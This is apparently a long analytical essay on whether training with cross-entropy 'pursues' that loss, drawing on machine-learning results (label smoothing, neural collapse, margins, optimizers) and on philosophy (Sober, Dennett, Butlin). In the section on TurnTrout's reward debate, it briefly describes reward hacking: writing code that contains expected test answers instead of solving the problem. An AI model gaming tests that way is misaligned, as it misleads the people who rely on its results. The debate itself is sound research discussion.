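Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion that smoothing harms distillation. They agreed that smoothing removes information but argued that it also moves similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, which makes them easier for the student to separate. On ImageNet, with a temperature of 1, training a ResNet-50 teacher with label smoothing raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% and a ResNet-50 student's from 76.3% to 77.1%.

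Temperature may explain much of the disagreement, as Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues proposed in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022). At a temperature of 1, their ResNet-18 student reached 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet with an ordinary teacher and 71.6% with a smoothed one. At a temperature of 3, the figures fell to 69.6% and 66.6%. They argue that a high temperature raises the probabilities of similar classes, so the student's features for one kind of poodle drift towards those for another, cancelling the extra distance that smoothing created. This explanation also fits the MNIST result, because Müller and colleagues used a method there that is equivalent to a high temperature.

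Some results do not fit this account. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student still did slightly better with the smoothed teacher at a temperature of 3 (75.8% against 75.4%). On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues found that distilling from smoothed teachers was no better than training the student directly with label smoothing, even though they used a temperature of 1. The tight clusters seem well established, but how much they harm distillation depends on the temperature, the student and the data.

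### Neural collapse

Taken to its limit, this clustering becomes neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described in networks that train on after reaching zero training error. They call this period the terminal phase. Four things happen as it continues:

- The features of each class shrink towards the class average.
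- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network in effect assigns each input to the nearest class average.

With three classes, the averages end up 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. With K classes, the cosine between any two averages is −1/(K − 1), so with 1,000 classes they are almost at right angles. Complete collapse would give a class separation of 1.

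The original work on neural collapse used cross-entropy, yet in the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, cross-entropy produced a class separation of only 0.349, the lowest of the nine losses. This is because those networks never reached the terminal phase. The researchers stopped training when accuracy on held-out images was highest, which for cross-entropy was after 146 epochs, when training accuracy was only 93.6%. With cross-entropy, class separation had peaked early in training and then fallen, while with the other losses it levelled off or kept rising.

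Collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its signs appear before the terminal phase and strengthen during it. Kornblith and colleagues found the same signs to different extents in networks trained with different losses. Under full collapse, every pair of class averages has the same cosine, so the standard deviation of these cosines is zero. In their networks it was 0.119 with cross-entropy, 0.096 with label smoothing and 0.045 with the cosine loss. The two findings are therefore compatible. Cross-entropy can lead to collapse if training continues long enough on data the network can fit, but when training on ImageNet would normally stop, networks trained with the other losses were closer to collapse.

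It is less clear whether collapse helps with the original task. Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new data and robustness improved during the terminal phase, but other changes happen during that phase too, including the growth in margins described earlier. According to *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show collapse on test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set coincided with worse results on test data or on other tasks.

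### What collapse is good for

Clustering each class's features tightly can make it easier to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting images of unfamiliar classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for transfer learning (−0.60).

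They then built networks in two parts. The first, the encoder, is trained with an extra loss term that pushes neighbouring feature vectors apart, which weakens collapse. The second has fixed weights arranged in the evenly spread pattern of neural collapse, which strengthens collapse. They measured transfer by the error rate of a new classifier trained on the features. For detection, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted the unfamiliar images it also accepts. The table gives averages over eight datasets.

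| VGG17 | Transfer error | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| New network, encoder | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| New network, second part | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The new network can use the encoder for transfer and the second part for detection, so it improves on the standard network at both. Its error rate on the original classes rose from 12.2% to 12.6%.

The correlations between layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because layers nearer the output are more collapsed but also more specialized for the original classes in other ways. The gain in transfer also depended heavily on a change in the encoder's normalization layers. With ordinary batch normalization, the encoder's transfer error was 52.0%, slightly worse than the standard network's. Harun and colleagues read this as further support for their account because the new normalization also weakened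 collapse, but the normalization could help transfer for other reasons. For a small vision Transformer, transfer error hardly improved (52.7% to 52.6%).

A model can get better at detecting unfamiliar classes without getting better at judging familiar ones. As described earlier, label smoothing tightens the clusters but makes a model worse at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct answers.

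### Is cross-entropy bad for features?

In transfer experiments, cross-entropy generally produced more broadly useful features than the alternatives tested, even though it keeps training the model after the model has the right answer. The eight alternatives that Kornblith and colleagues tested all separated the ImageNet classes more strongly, but their frozen features were worse for most other tasks. Harun and colleagues found that replacing cross-entropy with squared error raised the transfer error by 17.7 points and the share of unfamiliar images accepted by 6.7 points. Many of the alternatives limit the size of the logits or of the last layer's weights. Without such limits, training can lower cross-entropy by scaling up the logits, which leaves the arrangement of the features unchanged, so the features may end up separating the classes less strongly. This explanation is plausible, but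 the experiments did not test it directly.

Starvation is a weakness of cross-entropy, but its remedy can make features less useful for other tasks. Spectral decoupling penalizes squared logits, as does one of the nine losses in the ImageNet comparison. Spectral decoupling helped networks use shape as well as colour, and it doubled accuracy on blond men. On ImageNet, the similar penalty raised class separation from 0.349 to 0.601 and lowered transfer accuracy on cars from 60.3% to 48.3%. The spectral decoupling tests depended on a neglected feature that was relevant to the original labels, whereas transfer to cars depended on differences within classes that the original labels don't distinguish.

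Kornblith and colleagues see no reason why cross-entropy should give the best possible features for transfer. In their results, the cosine loss at a temperature of 0.01 beat cross-entropy on cars (62.9% against 60.3%) and birds (57.2% against 55.4%), though its ImageNet accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

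## What it means to say that training pursues something

Training on cross-entropy enlarges margins, raises confidence and shapes features in ways that accuracy does not require. Whether training therefore pursues cross-entropy depends on what "pursues" means. Someone who says so could be making any of five claims:

- The training program contains cross-entropy and computes its updates from it.
- Each update tends to lower cross-entropy.
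- The training process reaches low cross-entropy from many starting points and despite disturbances.
- The people who run the process want low cross-entropy.
- The trained model wants low cross-entropy.

### What would settle each claim

Reading the code settles whether the program contains cross-entropy. In most of the experiments described above, it does.

If the gradient is g and an update changes the weights by a small step d, the loss changes by about g·d. Gradient descent uses d = −ηg, where η is the learning rate, so the change is about −η‖g‖², which is negative unless the gradient is zero. Large steps can overshoot, and a step that lowers the loss on one random batch can raise it on other examples, so updates only tend to lower the loss. They also tend to lower other quantities. A step that raises the margin on an example lowers its cross-entropy, exponential loss and Brier score.

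*The ground of optimization* offers a definition that suits the claim about reaching low loss despite disturbances. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. The four-point example from the section on margins meets this definition. If someone halves the weights after a million steps, the closest margin drops from 13.8 to 6.9, but no answer changes. Further training brings the margin back to 13.8 in nearly another million steps. A process that responded only to training accuracy would not have changed the halved weights.

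Training can't always recover from a bad setting of the weights. If every ReLU unit in a layer outputs zero on every training input, no gradient reaches the weights that feed the layer, so gradient descent can't make the units active again.

The formula for the loss can't establish what the developers want. Their choices are better evidence, especially when loss and accuracy favour different models.

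The facts about cross-entropy do not show whether the trained model wants anything. An image classifier in use receives a picture without a label, so it has no loss to lower. Its margins would have grown in the same way during training whether or not the trained model wanted anything.

### Selection of and selection for

Low cross-entropy, high accuracy, large margins and large weights often occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them training responds to. Evolutionary biologists have the same difficulty with traits that always occur together. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) restates a distinction Sober introduced in 1984. There is selection *of* a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average, and selection *for* it only if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

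Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the toy as a cylinder divided by layers with holes in them, with smaller holes in the lower layer. The small balls happen to be red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow, so shaking the toy sends all the red balls to the bottom. There has been selection of red balls and of small balls, but selection only for smallness, since a small blue ball would also have reached the bottom and a large red one would not.

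The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection has no mind and so can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. For example, every heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that an experimenter could muffle the noise or stop the pumping and see which change reduced the animal's fitness. The causal fact this uncovers doesn't depend on a mind, even though running the experiment does. In the same way, training could select for a property without anyone or anything intending it.

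Ordinary training changes one network instead of sorting a population, so the adapted test is to change a single property of the model and see whether the loss and the updates respond. This test can separate large weights from large margins. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, doubling the hidden layer's weights and halving the output layer's changes the size of the weights but leaves every logit, and so the loss, the same. Since larger weights don't lower the loss without larger margins, cross-entropy selects for large margins, and large weights usually come with them.

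A small change in margin can also change accuracy when a larger one doesn't. With two classes, raising an example's margin from −0.001 to 0.001 corrects a wrong answer but barely changes the strength of the push, from 0.50025 to 0.49975. Raising the margin from 2 to 4 changes no answer but reduces the push from 0.12 to 0.02. Gradient descent therefore responds to the margin, not to whether the answer is correct. In Sober's terms, its steps select for lower cross-entropy, which results in selection of higher accuracy.

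This does not settle what the developers want. A toymaker might have chosen the hole sizes to collect the red balls, and the toy would still select for size.

Artiga points out that the test can't separate two properties when one guarantees the other. For example, no ball can be red without being coloured. On a single example, the margin and the cross-entropy determine each other, so neither can change while the other stays fixed. "Training selects for a large margin" and "training selects for a low loss" then describe the same fact. With several examples, the average margin doesn't determine the mean loss. Margins of 2 and 2 have the same average as margins of 0 and 4, but the mean loss is 0.13 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

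"Training selects for low loss" is also not very informative by itself, much like "evolution selects for fitness". Fodor complained that the theory of natural selection amounts to the truism that creatures flourish because of something about them or their situation. Sober answers that many biological models specify which trait selection favours and under what conditions. In one, selection favours producing daughters when a population has too many males, provided that mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. The informative results about cross-entropy likewise specify what training favours and when. For instance, gradient descent on separable data favours a large margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights.

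### Does describing training by a goal improve prediction?

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one calculates its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, as people do to predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

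Assuming that a chess opponent wants to win reduces a long list of legal moves to a few likely ones. Almost any object's behaviour can also be described in terms of beliefs and desires. A lectern, for example, behaves as a rational agent would if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett objects that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern wouldn't move.

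Dennett also argues that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are objective. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they do not see that many other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed something real about the market.

The current weights, the batch and the update rule determine the result of a single gradient descent step exactly, so they predict it better than a goal does. Saying that training "wants low cross-entropy" predicts only that the loss will probably fall. Taken literally, it also gives wrong predictions. Once a linear model separates the training data, multiplying its weights by a huge number would bring the loss close to zero at once. A rational agent that wanted only low loss would do this, but gradient descent enlarges the weights slowly. The supposed desire also doesn't explain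 why gradient descent and sign descent approach different separators.

Attributing a goal to training is more useful over a whole run. Someone who knows little about a network's weights can often predict that its training loss will end up low. They can also predict that if brightness stops distinguishing the dogs from the cats, the network will learn to use something else. Many different sequences of updates would produce these results, so there is a real pattern of the kind Dennett describes. But engineers designed the procedure to lower the loss, so the design stance yields the same predictions without attributing beliefs to the procedure.

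*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that describing a system by its goal must show what its behaviours have in common in a way that a description of its mechanisms would miss. An animal seeking food meets this condition, because it does so in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those behaviours. A thermostat fails because one mechanism explains everything it does, and gradient descent fails because the same update rule produces every step. Dennett treats the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs and might treat gradient descent the same way.

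Biologists make a similar distinction between a process and its products. They often find it useful to treat organisms as if they were agents, but according to a summary of Okasha's 2023 paper on concepts of agency in biology, they do not usually treat evolution that way.

### Turner on reward and loss

The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2022), argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes an agent without specifying what the agent should want. His essay concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. If an agent receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever computations led it to do so. The agent may come to care about putting rubbish away and not about the reward. Turner says that a loss signal likewise reshapes a model through its updates.

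TurnTrout argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce organisms that make this their aim. Selection for reward also favours seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward in training. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward.

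Several researchers disputed this in the comments. Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than just trying to complete the task. He therefore expected gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time. Richard Ngo agreed with part of the argument but thought TurnTrout had stated it far too strongly and had overestimated how many people had made the mistake.

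Chris van Merwijk questioned whether the dispute was about more than words. He described two people who agree that the reward function affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the model already performs, but disagree about whether to call it an objective. TurnTrout answered that the wording matters, because people who call reward an objective keep drawing wrong conclusions about what agents will want.

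In a later post, TurnTrout withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it had formed other aims, but language models already learn the concept in pretraining. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning. He also distinguishes seeking reward for its own sake from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem.

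This debate is mainly about the aims of trained agents, so neither side's arguments show whether training pursues cross-entropy. But Van Merwijk's point also applies to training. Two people who agree on how cross-entropy changes the weights can still disagree about whether to call it the objective, and they need not be disagreeing about any fact about training.

In a post on the word "loss", TurnTrout distinguishes four uses of the term: the computation a machine carries out, the mathematical function, a loss that supposedly represents a goal, and a loss that an agent cares about. He would keep the first two and stop saying that a loss represents or is "aligned with" a goal, because it is unclear what predictions follow from such a statement.

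His complaint applies to the claim that cross-entropy represents the goal of accuracy. That claim could be read in two clearer ways. One is that a model with low enough cross-entropy must be accurate, which the bound given at the start guarantees. The other is that training on cross-entropy usually produces accurate models, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Which learning systems have goals?

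Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks which learning systems count as agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent must learn to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, since it learns to output "panda" when its internal activity indicates a panda.

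Butlin thinks this makes agency too easy. He adds that the learning process must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, meets this further condition. It estimates the future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s, then corrects the estimate in the direction of

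R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best next action. Suppose a move earns nothing immediately, its current estimate is 4, the best next action is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The correction is +5, so DQN learns to value the move for what it makes possible later.

AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the correct label. According to Butlin's account, it therefore has the function of classifying images but has no goals. Base language models have no goals on this account either, for the same reason. The account also depends on how a system was trained, not just how it behaves, so a network trained on labelled examples to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent, even if it played exactly as DQN does.

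The training procedure itself also fails Butlin's test if it is ordinary gradient descent. Its outputs are weight updates, and each update affects the next gradient it receives. But its update rule is fixed, so it does not learn which updates lead to lower loss later. If training pursues cross-entropy, it does so in a sense that does not require agency.

### Three hard cases

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a small push, although no program, designer or desire is involved. If "pursues" only means reaching a target from many starting points and despite disturbances, training pursues low cross-entropy much as the ball pursues the bottom. This sense is weak but still useful, because it predicts what will happen after a disturbance. A system can move towards a target without getting closer at every moment, as the ball does when it rolls past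 the bottom and partway up the other side.

Two losses can rank all models identically and still train them differently. Suppose one network trains on the mean cross-entropy L and another on L². Because L is never negative, any model with a lower L also has a lower L². But the gradient of L² is 2L times the gradient of L, so it is a fiftieth as large when L is 0.01. On separable data, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate enlarges the margins about half as fast under L². Squaring the loss on each random batch can also change the direction of training, because batches with a high loss count for more.

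The two losses have the same surplus preferences but exert different surplus pressures. Apart from the difference in their code, it is hard to say that one network pursues L and the other L². Whatever lowers one loss lowers the other, and Sober's test can't distinguish them.

In the last case, rounding makes the program's gradient differ from the gradient of the stated loss. In the earlier example with logits (9, −9, −9), standard 32-bit code returns zero for the labelled class, so the three gradient entries no longer sum to zero, as the gradient of cross-entropy must. A small step on these logits against the returned gradient still lowers the true loss, about a third as fast as the correct step would. The updates can therefore tend to lower cross-entropy even when the code computes its gradient incorrectly.

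TurnTrout distinguishes the computation that produces the updates from the mathematical function the developers meant to implement. Barron and colleagues treated a mismatch between the two as a fault and changed the code to fit the formula. That suggests they wanted the program to follow cross-entropy, but they also reported the benefit of the correction as higher test accuracy.

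## Does the surplus show that training pursues cross-entropy?

Training on cross-entropy keeps changing a model in ways that accuracy does not call for. This suggests an argument that training was never after accuracy:

1. Where accuracy and cross-entropy diverge, training follows cross-entropy.
2. When two candidate aims of a process diverge, the process pursues the one it follows.
3. So training pursues cross-entropy and not accuracy.

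"Training" can refer to two processes. One is the update loop, the program that repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient and changes the weights. The other is the wider process, which also includes the people, and sometimes other programs, that choose the loss, the settings, the stopping time and which copy of the network to keep. The experiments on margins and confidence mainly concern the update loop, so it makes sense to test the argument there first.

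### Does the update loop follow cross-entropy?

The clearest support for the first premise is a case in which lowering cross-entropy reduces accuracy. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its logit for the positive class is w times a single feature. The training set has seven positive examples, six with a feature value of 1 and one with a value of −10. The model classifies six of the seven correctly (86%) if w is positive, but only one (14%) if w is negative.

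Suppose training starts at w = 0.5. The six correct examples push the weight up with a total strength of about 2.3, and the seventh pushes it down with a strength of about 9.9, because its feature is ten times as large. Gradient descent with small steps therefore lowers the weight past zero to about −0.08, where it stops. The mean loss falls from 1.12 to 0.68, and accuracy falls from 86% to 14%.

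An outright conflict like this one can occur on the training set only if the model cannot fit the data. Most of the image networks described above reached a training accuracy of about 100%. After that, further updates don't affect accuracy unless they make an answer wrong, so the fact that updates continue rules out accuracy as the aim of the training loop. It doesn't establish that cross-entropy is the aim, because updates would also continue under other candidate aims. The table compares four candidates.

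| Candidate aim | After training error reaches zero | Loss on held-out examples | With a different optimizer | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training set | Weights stop changing | Stays constant | Any error-free classifier will do | Weights may shrink as long as no answer changes |
| Cross-entropy on the training set | Margins grow without limit | May rise, since these examples don't count | Loss still approaches zero, in no particular direction | Margins still grow without limit |
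| True probabilities | Confidence stops at the true frequencies | Falls to its minimum and stays there | Same probabilities | Same probabilities |
| Largest margin in the optimizer's norm | Weights keep turning towards the maximum-margin direction | No prediction, since scale doesn't matter | A different direction | Same direction, at any scale |
| What happens | Margins grow and weights turn | Rises in many runs | Loss approaches zero in a different direction | Margins stop growing |

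Accuracy on the training examples fails in the first column. Accuracy on new examples doesn't explain the later updates either, because the training loop uses no test labels. Those updates can still improve it. The textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* describes how test error often keeps falling long after training error has reached zero, because pushing the classes further apart makes the classifier more reliable. In a linear model, though, growth in scale doesn't change the top class for any input, so no kind of top-class accuracy can explain that growth.

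### When true probabilities remain a candidate

The true probabilities are not the target of training when a flexible model trains repeatedly on a small, noisy dataset. In one theorem, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues stop gradient descent as soon as the training loss falls to the level that the true weights would give. An ordinary update loop continues past that point because the training loss can still fall.

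Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, saw the same thing in deep networks. They trained image classifiers on subsets of several datasets, some with only a few images per class, and kept training after the networks had memorized the labels. Cross-entropy on held-out images rose sharply, while the error rate stayed roughly flat. They suggest that the decision boundaries mostly stayed the same while the networks became overconfident.

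This candidate is more plausible when no example repeats. Each fresh batch then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss over the whole data distribution, according to the textbook chapter. The true probabilities minimize that expected loss. As far as the model class allows, lowering cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to approaching the true probabilities, and no experiment on the training loop could show that it pursues one and not the other. Language models that see each text about once in pretraining come close to this case.

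### Margins as a joint effect of loss and optimizer

The largest margin is a more serious candidate for what training pursues, because it predicts the direction of the weights, which cross-entropy alone does not. One way to decide between the two is to change the loss while keeping the same optimizer. If gradient descent pursued the largest Euclidean margin, any loss that keeps falling as margins grow should lead to that margin.

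With eight positive examples at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), weights (a, b) give margins of a and b. The direction (1, 1) has the largest Euclidean margin. Under cross-entropy, a stays ahead of b by about log 8, or 2.1. This gap becomes negligible as both grow, so the direction approaches (1, 1). Under a loss that falls as 1/m at large margins m, the gradient from each example shrinks only as 1/m², so the eight identical examples continue to affect the direction and a approaches twice b. The normalized margin then approaches 0.45, instead of 0.71 under cross-entropy.

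The direction that gradient descent approaches here, (2, 1), is also the direction with the lowest loss among weights of a given large length. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, for linear models with any convex loss that keeps falling towards zero. If no finite weights minimize the loss, gradient descent approaches the same direction as the lowest-loss weights of a given Euclidean length, as that length increases, provided that either direction converges. So the loss and the Euclidean norm together explain the direction, without assuming that training separately aims to enlarge the normalized margin.

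Changes in the optimizer also count against the idea that training pursues a margin, because it can be hard to tell which margin an optimizer favours. Muon is meant to even out the singular values of each gradient matrix, which leads to the largest spectral margin. In practice, it divides the matrix by its size plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applies five rounds of a polynomial that approximately evens out the singular values. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this version ends at the largest Frobenius margin, which is measured relative to the Euclidean length of all the weights together. This is because once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, each step is almost proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

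Without the constant, the trained weights may maximize neither the Frobenius margin nor the spectral margin. Suppose there is one positive example, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1 give the largest Frobenius margin, and equal diagonal weights give the largest spectral margin. One round of a simpler polynomial gives a ratio of about 1.57, and further training never changes it.

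The theorem about practical Muon describes a distant limit that real runs may never get close to. For inputs of length 1, its step-size condition requires a learning rate below one billionth at the default settings, even without momentum. The limit's distance also makes it hard to say which margin Muon pursues, since the answer depends on a stabilizing constant and on how long training runs.

Adam raises the same problem. As described earlier, its steps come to resemble gradient descent once the gradients fall far below its stability constant ε. Fan and Szepesvári show that, with a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin above that of any max-norm solution grows as a power of 1/ε. By the time the steps resemble gradient descent, the weight vector is already long, and turning it takes a movement of comparable length, which gradient descent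 makes very slowly. If Adam with a batch size of one pursues a margin at all, the norm that defines the margin depends on the data, as Baek and colleagues show for a close approximation of the algorithm. Because the norm has to change with ε, the batch size and the data, it looks more like a summary of where training went than an aim that predicted it.

### How weight decay amends the candidate

Cross-entropy on the training set gives the wrong prediction for the last column, because weight decay stops the margins from growing. In ordinary gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ has the same effect as adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so training follows that sum rather than cross-entropy alone.

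AdamW needs a different amendment. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that if AdamW converges, under mild conditions on the learning rate, it reaches a point that meets the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest weight. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) gives the limit explicitly:

minimize L(θ) subject to |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight θᵢ.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) treats Muon with weight decay similarly, with a limit on the spectral norm of each matrix.

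The AdamW result ignores the stability constant ε, which is added to avoid division by zero but can greatly affect where training stops. In the earlier example with a single weight, λ = 0.1 gives a limit of 10, and AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁸ stops almost exactly there. With λ = 0.01 the limit is 100, but training stops at the 19.8 calculated earlier, because ε weakens the push from the loss.

Cross-entropy on the training set fits the update loop best of the four candidates, if we add whatever penalty or limit the weight decay imposes. Where examples don't repeat, the true probabilities fit about equally well. The loop follows cross-entropy only locally, taking small steps downhill from the current weights, so it can leave a useful feature almost unlearned even though learning it would lower the loss.

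### Following and pursuing

The second premise is false as a general rule, because a process can follow one quantity while pursuing another if some part of it can detect the difference and correct for it. For example, a sailor who steers by compass follows magnetic north. Where magnetic and true north diverge, the ship drifts off course, but the sailor is trying to reach a place due north and would correct the heading after looking at a chart.

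The update loop has no equivalent of the sailor's chart. It may print the accuracy after each epoch, but it doesn't use the number. In the seven-example case, accuracy fell from 86% to 14% and nothing in the loop corrected the drop. Inferring that the loop pursues what it follows is therefore safer than inferring the same about the sailor, but the inference faces three other objections.

One objection to saying that training pursues cross-entropy is that the claim is trivial. The program computes every update from the gradient of cross-entropy, so anyone who has read the code knows that the updates will tend to lower it. If that is all "pursuing" means, we don't need the surplus as evidence. A loop that trains on the hinge loss pursues the hinge loss in the same sense, although it stops once every margin passes a set value. The supposed aim also changes whenever someone edits the line that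 defines the loss. *EXACT* (2022), for instance, trains on sampled accuracy itself instead of a surrogate.

The conclusion may be true of the loop, but the objection succeeds with two exceptions, because the surplus otherwise adds almost nothing to the case for it. A defender of the argument can reply that the code doesn't show where the updates lead, since it took a proof to establish that margins grow without limit and an experiment to find that this growth could go along with falling validation error. But these are discoveries about the consequences of following cross-entropy, and nobody doubted that the loop followed it. The first exception is that the surplus would be real evidence for someone who had the saved copies of a network but not the code, because margins that kept growing long after training error reached zero would rule out the hinge loss. The second is that the surplus can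 reveal that code departs from its formula, as when rounding removes part of the gradient.

### Would training also pursue margins?

The second premise may also imply too much. Many classifiers separate the same training data, and gradient descent moves toward the one with the largest Euclidean margin. If a process pursues whatever it follows, training seems to pursue that margin too. Yet Soudry and colleagues emphasize that the objective includes neither the length of the weights nor any condition on the margin.

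The natural reply is that several outcomes can satisfy an aim equally well, and the means then determine which one occurs. A person who wants to walk to the opposite corner of a city grid has many equally short routes. If they habitually go straight until the road ends, they will take one of these routes without pursuing that one in particular. Similarly, every direction that separates the data can bring cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, and the optimizer determines which direction training takes.

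The comparison isn't perfect, because the directions have equal loss only in the limit of infinite length. At the same finite Euclidean length, the direction with the larger smallest margin has the lower loss once that length is large enough. But the choice of Euclidean length comes from the optimizer rather than from cross-entropy, and optimizers can use other measures of step size.

One can test the reply by changing the means, here the optimizer, and checking what stays the same. Soudry and colleagues multiplied the second feature of their small dataset by 20 and trained on it with both gradient descent and Adam. Both classified every training example correctly. Gradient descent approached the largest Euclidean margin, while Adam's weights still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs. The loss falls under both optimizers, but they favour different margins, so a defender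 of the reply can treat the loss as the aim and the type of margin as a product of the means.

This reply avoids one absurd result, but it also weakens the argument. Models that classify every training example correctly are tied on accuracy, and cross-entropy selects among them by pushing margins up. Someone who thinks that training pursues accuracy can therefore give the same reply, that accuracy is the aim, cross-entropy is the means, and the extra confidence comes from how cross-entropy breaks the tie. By this reasoning, the extra confidence is no evidence that training pursues cross-entropy, just as the way an optimizer breaks ties is no evidence that training pursues a margin.

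Only cases where lowering cross-entropy conflicts with raising accuracy can distinguish the two views. The seven-example case is such a conflict for the update loop. Most of the surplus in deep networks involves no such conflict, because it appears after training accuracy can no longer improve.

When a network fits noisy labels, its training loss falls while its error rate on new data can rise. This conflict is between fitting the training set and predicting new data, whether one measures the fit by cross-entropy or accuracy. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved that for a broad class of problems with noisy labels and more features than examples, any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time needs only polynomially many. A method that maximized training accuracy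 directly would also fit every label, so it would have the same problem.

### Is the surplus like exhaust heat?

Perhaps the surplus effects of training are by-products and don't show what training pursues. A car engine, similarly, gives off heat whenever it runs, but the heat doesn't show what the engine is for.

Some of these effects are clearly by-products of training, because they do nothing to lower the training loss. They include rising loss on held-out examples, features that transfer poorly to other tasks, and large weights in themselves, as the earlier example of the rescaled ReLU network showed. Training reliably produces overconfidence on new images, but this doesn't show that training pursues overconfidence, just as an engine's hot exhaust doesn't show that the engine pursues exhaust.

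Comparing growing margins on the training examples to an engine's exhaust heat does not show that the training loop pursues something other than cross-entropy. Exhaust heat leaves the engine without turning the wheels, whereas a larger margin on a single example is the same thing as a lower loss on that example.

But for a person who wants only the right answers, the extra margin on examples the model already classifies correctly is largely waste, much as engine heat is for a driver. The driver may use some of the heat to warm the cabin, and the person may find a use for the probabilities. Whether the margin is a product or a by-product depends on the purposes of the people who run the update loop, since the loop itself has none.

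### The case that the wider process pursues accuracy

If the process includes the people, it has something like the sailor's chart, because they can see when accuracy on a validation set has diverged from the loss and do something about it.

The textbook chapter distinguishes machine learning from pure optimization, where lowering the cost function is a goal "in and of itself". In machine learning, people lower one function in the hope of improving another that they cannot optimize directly, such as accuracy on test data. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, accuracy isn't differentiable, so "we pluck out of thin air a differentiable loss function" and hope for good results in evaluation.

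How people train models is better evidence of their aim than how they describe it. According to the textbook chapter, they typically stop training when the error on a validation set stops improving, often while the gradient of the surrogate loss is still large. Someone who wanted the lowest possible training loss would have no reason to stop there. Kornblith and colleagues set aside 50,046 of the ImageNet training images to tune each loss's settings and choose when to stop. They gave up the chance to lower the training loss on those images to make these choices better.

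A person who chooses when to stop training does something roughly comparable to adding a penalty to the loss. For smooth convex losses, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compared the weights at each stopping time with those from a corresponding strength of weight decay. The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

Some developers have automated part of this work. *AlignedHPO* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts the settings of a training loss by following the gradient of a validation objective built around the measure the developers care about. One such measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The training loss is explicitly a means here, and the program changes it when a different setting is expected to improve the AUC.

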